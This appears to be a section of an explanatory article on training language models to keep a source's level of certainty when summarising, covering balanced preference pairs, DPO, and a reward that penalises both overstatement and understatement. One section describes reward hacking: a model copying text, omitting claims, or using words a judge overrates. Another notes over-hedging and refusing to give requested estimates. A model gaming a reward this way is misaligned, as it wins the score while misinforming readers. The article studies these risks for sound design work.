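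Developers' published rules for their models focus on the model's own confidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Applied to a summary, that ranking would favour changing "may cause" to "causes" whenever the claim is true. Neither passage covers how confident a summary should sound when its source is uncertain.

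### Matching each source with the right rewrite

As future work, Belem and colleagues suggest training models to preserve certainty using examples of faithful rewrites, preferences between rewrites, and a reward that penalizes changes in certainty. Nobody seems to have published a model trained specifically for this purpose. The rest of this section describes an untested design that combines their suggestions with techniques from related work.

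The training data could start with one claim written at several levels of certainty. Each version serves as a source, and each has a rewrite at the same level. The same rewrites can then form preference pairs:

| Source | Preferred rewrite | Rejected rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug may reduce headaches." | "Patients may get fewer headaches." | "Patients get fewer headaches." |
| "The drug reduces headaches." | "Patients get fewer headaches." | "Patients may get fewer headaches." |

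Both rewrites appear in both rows, with their roles reversed. A model that always prefers the hedged version, or always prefers the plain one, gets one row right and one wrong. A model can reliably get both right only by reading the source. Ordinary preference data doesn't have this balance, and raters' slight dislike of hedges can push a model toward the plain version.

Preference pairs should also cover vague amounts. If the source reads "sales fell sharply", the preferred rewrite keeps the vague description and the rejected one gives "23%". If the source gives "23%", the preferred rewrite keeps the figure and the rejected one replaces it with "sharply". Some pairs should include conversions that the source supports. Without them, the model might learn to avoid any number that doesn't appear word for word in the source.

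The training examples at each level of vagueness should include claims the model treats as true and claims it treats as false. Otherwise, the model could learn to preserve "may" only for claims it treats as doubtful, and the problem Zahraei and colleagues found would remain.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* offers a way to produce the different levels. The researchers collected hedges from several models and had another model insert each one into unverifiable statements. Because the statements were neither clearly true nor clearly false, ratings of how confident they sounded depended mainly on the hedge. Each hedge's ratings were stored as a curve. To rewrite an answer, the system finds the hedges whose curves are closest to a target confidence and gives them to an editing model.

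In that system, the target comes from how often similar answers were correct. A developer could replace it with the certainty of the source sentence and generate rewrites using the same procedure. Language models produced the ratings, so people would need to check them, especially in fields with their own conventions, such as "rule out" in medical notes.

### Making pairs that differ only in certainty

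DPO learns directly from pairs like these, without a separate reward model. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) already uses it to make summaries more consistent with their sources. Let *y*⁺ be the preferred rewrite and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave it. For each pair, training reduces

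−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from the original. At the start, π and π₀ are equal and the value is about 0.69. If the preferred rewrite becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the value falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

This formula has no term for certainty, so the model learns from whatever differs between the two texts. If the preferred rewrite is usually longer, the model may learn to write more. Hedges make this likely, because "patients may get fewer headaches" is longer than "patients get fewer headaches". The reversed pairs help because each rewrite is preferred as often as it is rejected.

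For longer texts, a program can filter out unsuitable pairs. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes such a filter for summaries about patients. The filter keeps a pair only if one summary scores clearly higher for support from the evidence and the two summaries' counts differ by no more than a set limit. A filter for certainty could require that both summaries make the same claims in about the same number of words and differ only in certainty or exactness.

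### A reward that counts lost precision too

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output rather than a choice between two outputs. A simple score would penalize any claim stronger than the source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) develops a measure that could serve this purpose. The paper studies AI systems that read many documents and write a report with citations.

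For each main conclusion in a report, one program searches the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5. On four sets of research questions, 85–93% of conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 25–27% for GPT Sol 5.6 with web search.

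The measure is useful for finding conclusions that are stronger or broader than their evidence, but it would be risky as the only reward because a model could probably improve its score by hedging everything. A better reward would penalize understatement too.

The following formula is an illustration that uses two measures described earlier. δ is the change in certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the added precision in bits, which is negative when the output is vaguer than the source. For each claim,

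reward = 1 − |δ| − |*b*|/10.

The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so a loss lowers the score as much as a gain of the same size. A claim the output leaves out scores 0. An invented claim or a figure outside the source's range scores −1.

Suppose the source says, "The drug may cut attacks by 20–30%." Assume that readers rate the certainty of "may" at 0.5, a plain statement at 0.95 and "might possibly" at 0.3. Four outputs would score as follows:

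| Output | Change in certainty | Added bits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients may have 20–30% fewer attacks." | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "The drug cuts attacks by 20–30%." | +0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| "The drug cuts attacks by 23%." | +0.45 | +3.3 | 0.22 |
| "The drug might possibly cut attacks." | −0.20 | −3.3 | 0.47 |

The source's range is 10 points wide and "23%" covers about one point, so the figure adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of precision. "Might possibly cut attacks" allows any reduction up to 100%, a range ten times as wide as the source's, so it loses 3.3 bits. If the reward penalized only added certainty and precision, this overly vague sentence would earn 1.00, the same as the faithful one.

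A hospital might consider a dropped hedge worse than an extra one and want to penalize it more. But when the source's certainty is hard to judge, unequal penalties favor understatement. If added certainty is penalized three times as heavily as lost certainty, the model scores best with wording that has only a one-in-four chance of sounding surer than the source, so it would understate most of these claims. Equal penalties avoid this bias, and a developer who chooses unequal ones should expect more hedging.

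The penalties also need to apply to each claim before any averaging. Otherwise, a strengthened claim and a weakened one could cancel out, much as increases and decreases did under the prompts that Belem and colleagues tested.

For words with no agreed range, such as "several", nobody can calculate *b*. The reward could instead subtract a fixed amount, such as 0.3, for any number that the source doesn't support. The weights are arbitrary too, so a developer would have to adjust them until the reward ranked outputs roughly as careful readers do.

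### How a model could earn the reward without doing the job

Training tends to find the easiest way to earn a reward, and this reward has several weaknesses. A model that copied the source word for word would score a perfect 1.00. For a summary or a letter to a patient, the reward must therefore also depend on whether the output fits the length limit or is easy to read. A penalty for copying should apply only to long passages, because the model should often repeat a word like "possibly" from the source.

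The model could also leave out uncertain claims. A claim it omits earns 0, while one it reports well can earn up to 1, so the model gives up potential reward by omitting claims. But every summary has to leave something out, and a developer would need to specify which claims matter. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, deals with a related problem. Its judge compares a caption with a reference and counts errors in the differences. If finding no differences earned full marks, a short or non-committal caption could get them, so the method gives a neutral reward instead.

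A more serious problem is that the model may learn to raise the judge's score without informing readers any better. The judge model that Belem and colleagues used agrees imperfectly with readers, and they validated it only for comparing a source with a rewrite of the same claim. During training, a model produces thousands of rewrites and will favour any wording that the judge overrates. For example, it might learn to use "reportedly" because the judge scores it as a strong hedge, even if readers barely notice the word.

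Adding a different kind of scorer would make this harder. Tao and colleagues trained a small program on people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident different wordings sounded. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. It also costs almost nothing to run, which matters in training because every output needs a score.

The program's accuracy is probably lower than it looks. The researchers began with 50,000 ratings and kept only 12,762, mainly by removing those far from the typical rating for each level of confidence. This removed careless answers, but probably also some real disagreement between readers. The program also learned from answers to factual questions rather than from reports of what an author thinks. A developer should therefore use people for the final test, or at least a judge that wasn't used in training.

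Training may not be worth it for every use. A system can instead write several versions and keep the one that a judge rates closest to the source, which Belem and colleagues also suggest. For comparison, the study of patient summaries had a model write eight summaries and a program choose the best. This method performed well in the comparison, but the model had to write eight times as much for each summary. Developers could also use it to check whether the judge chooses well before they spend money on training with it.

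A model that has learned never to add a figure might refuse when a user asks for one. A manager who has read in a memo that sales "will probably recover" may reasonably ask how likely that is. The model should be able to answer, "The memo gives no figure, but my own estimate is about 65%."

When an answer reports what a memo says and then adds the model's own estimate, the two parts need different rewards. The developer should reward the statement about the memo for matching the source, and grade the estimate with a Brier score once the outcome is known. Training on estimates would require old documents whose predictions have since come true or failed. The developer would have to choose events whose outcomes the model hasn't read about, or it could score well by remembering what happened.
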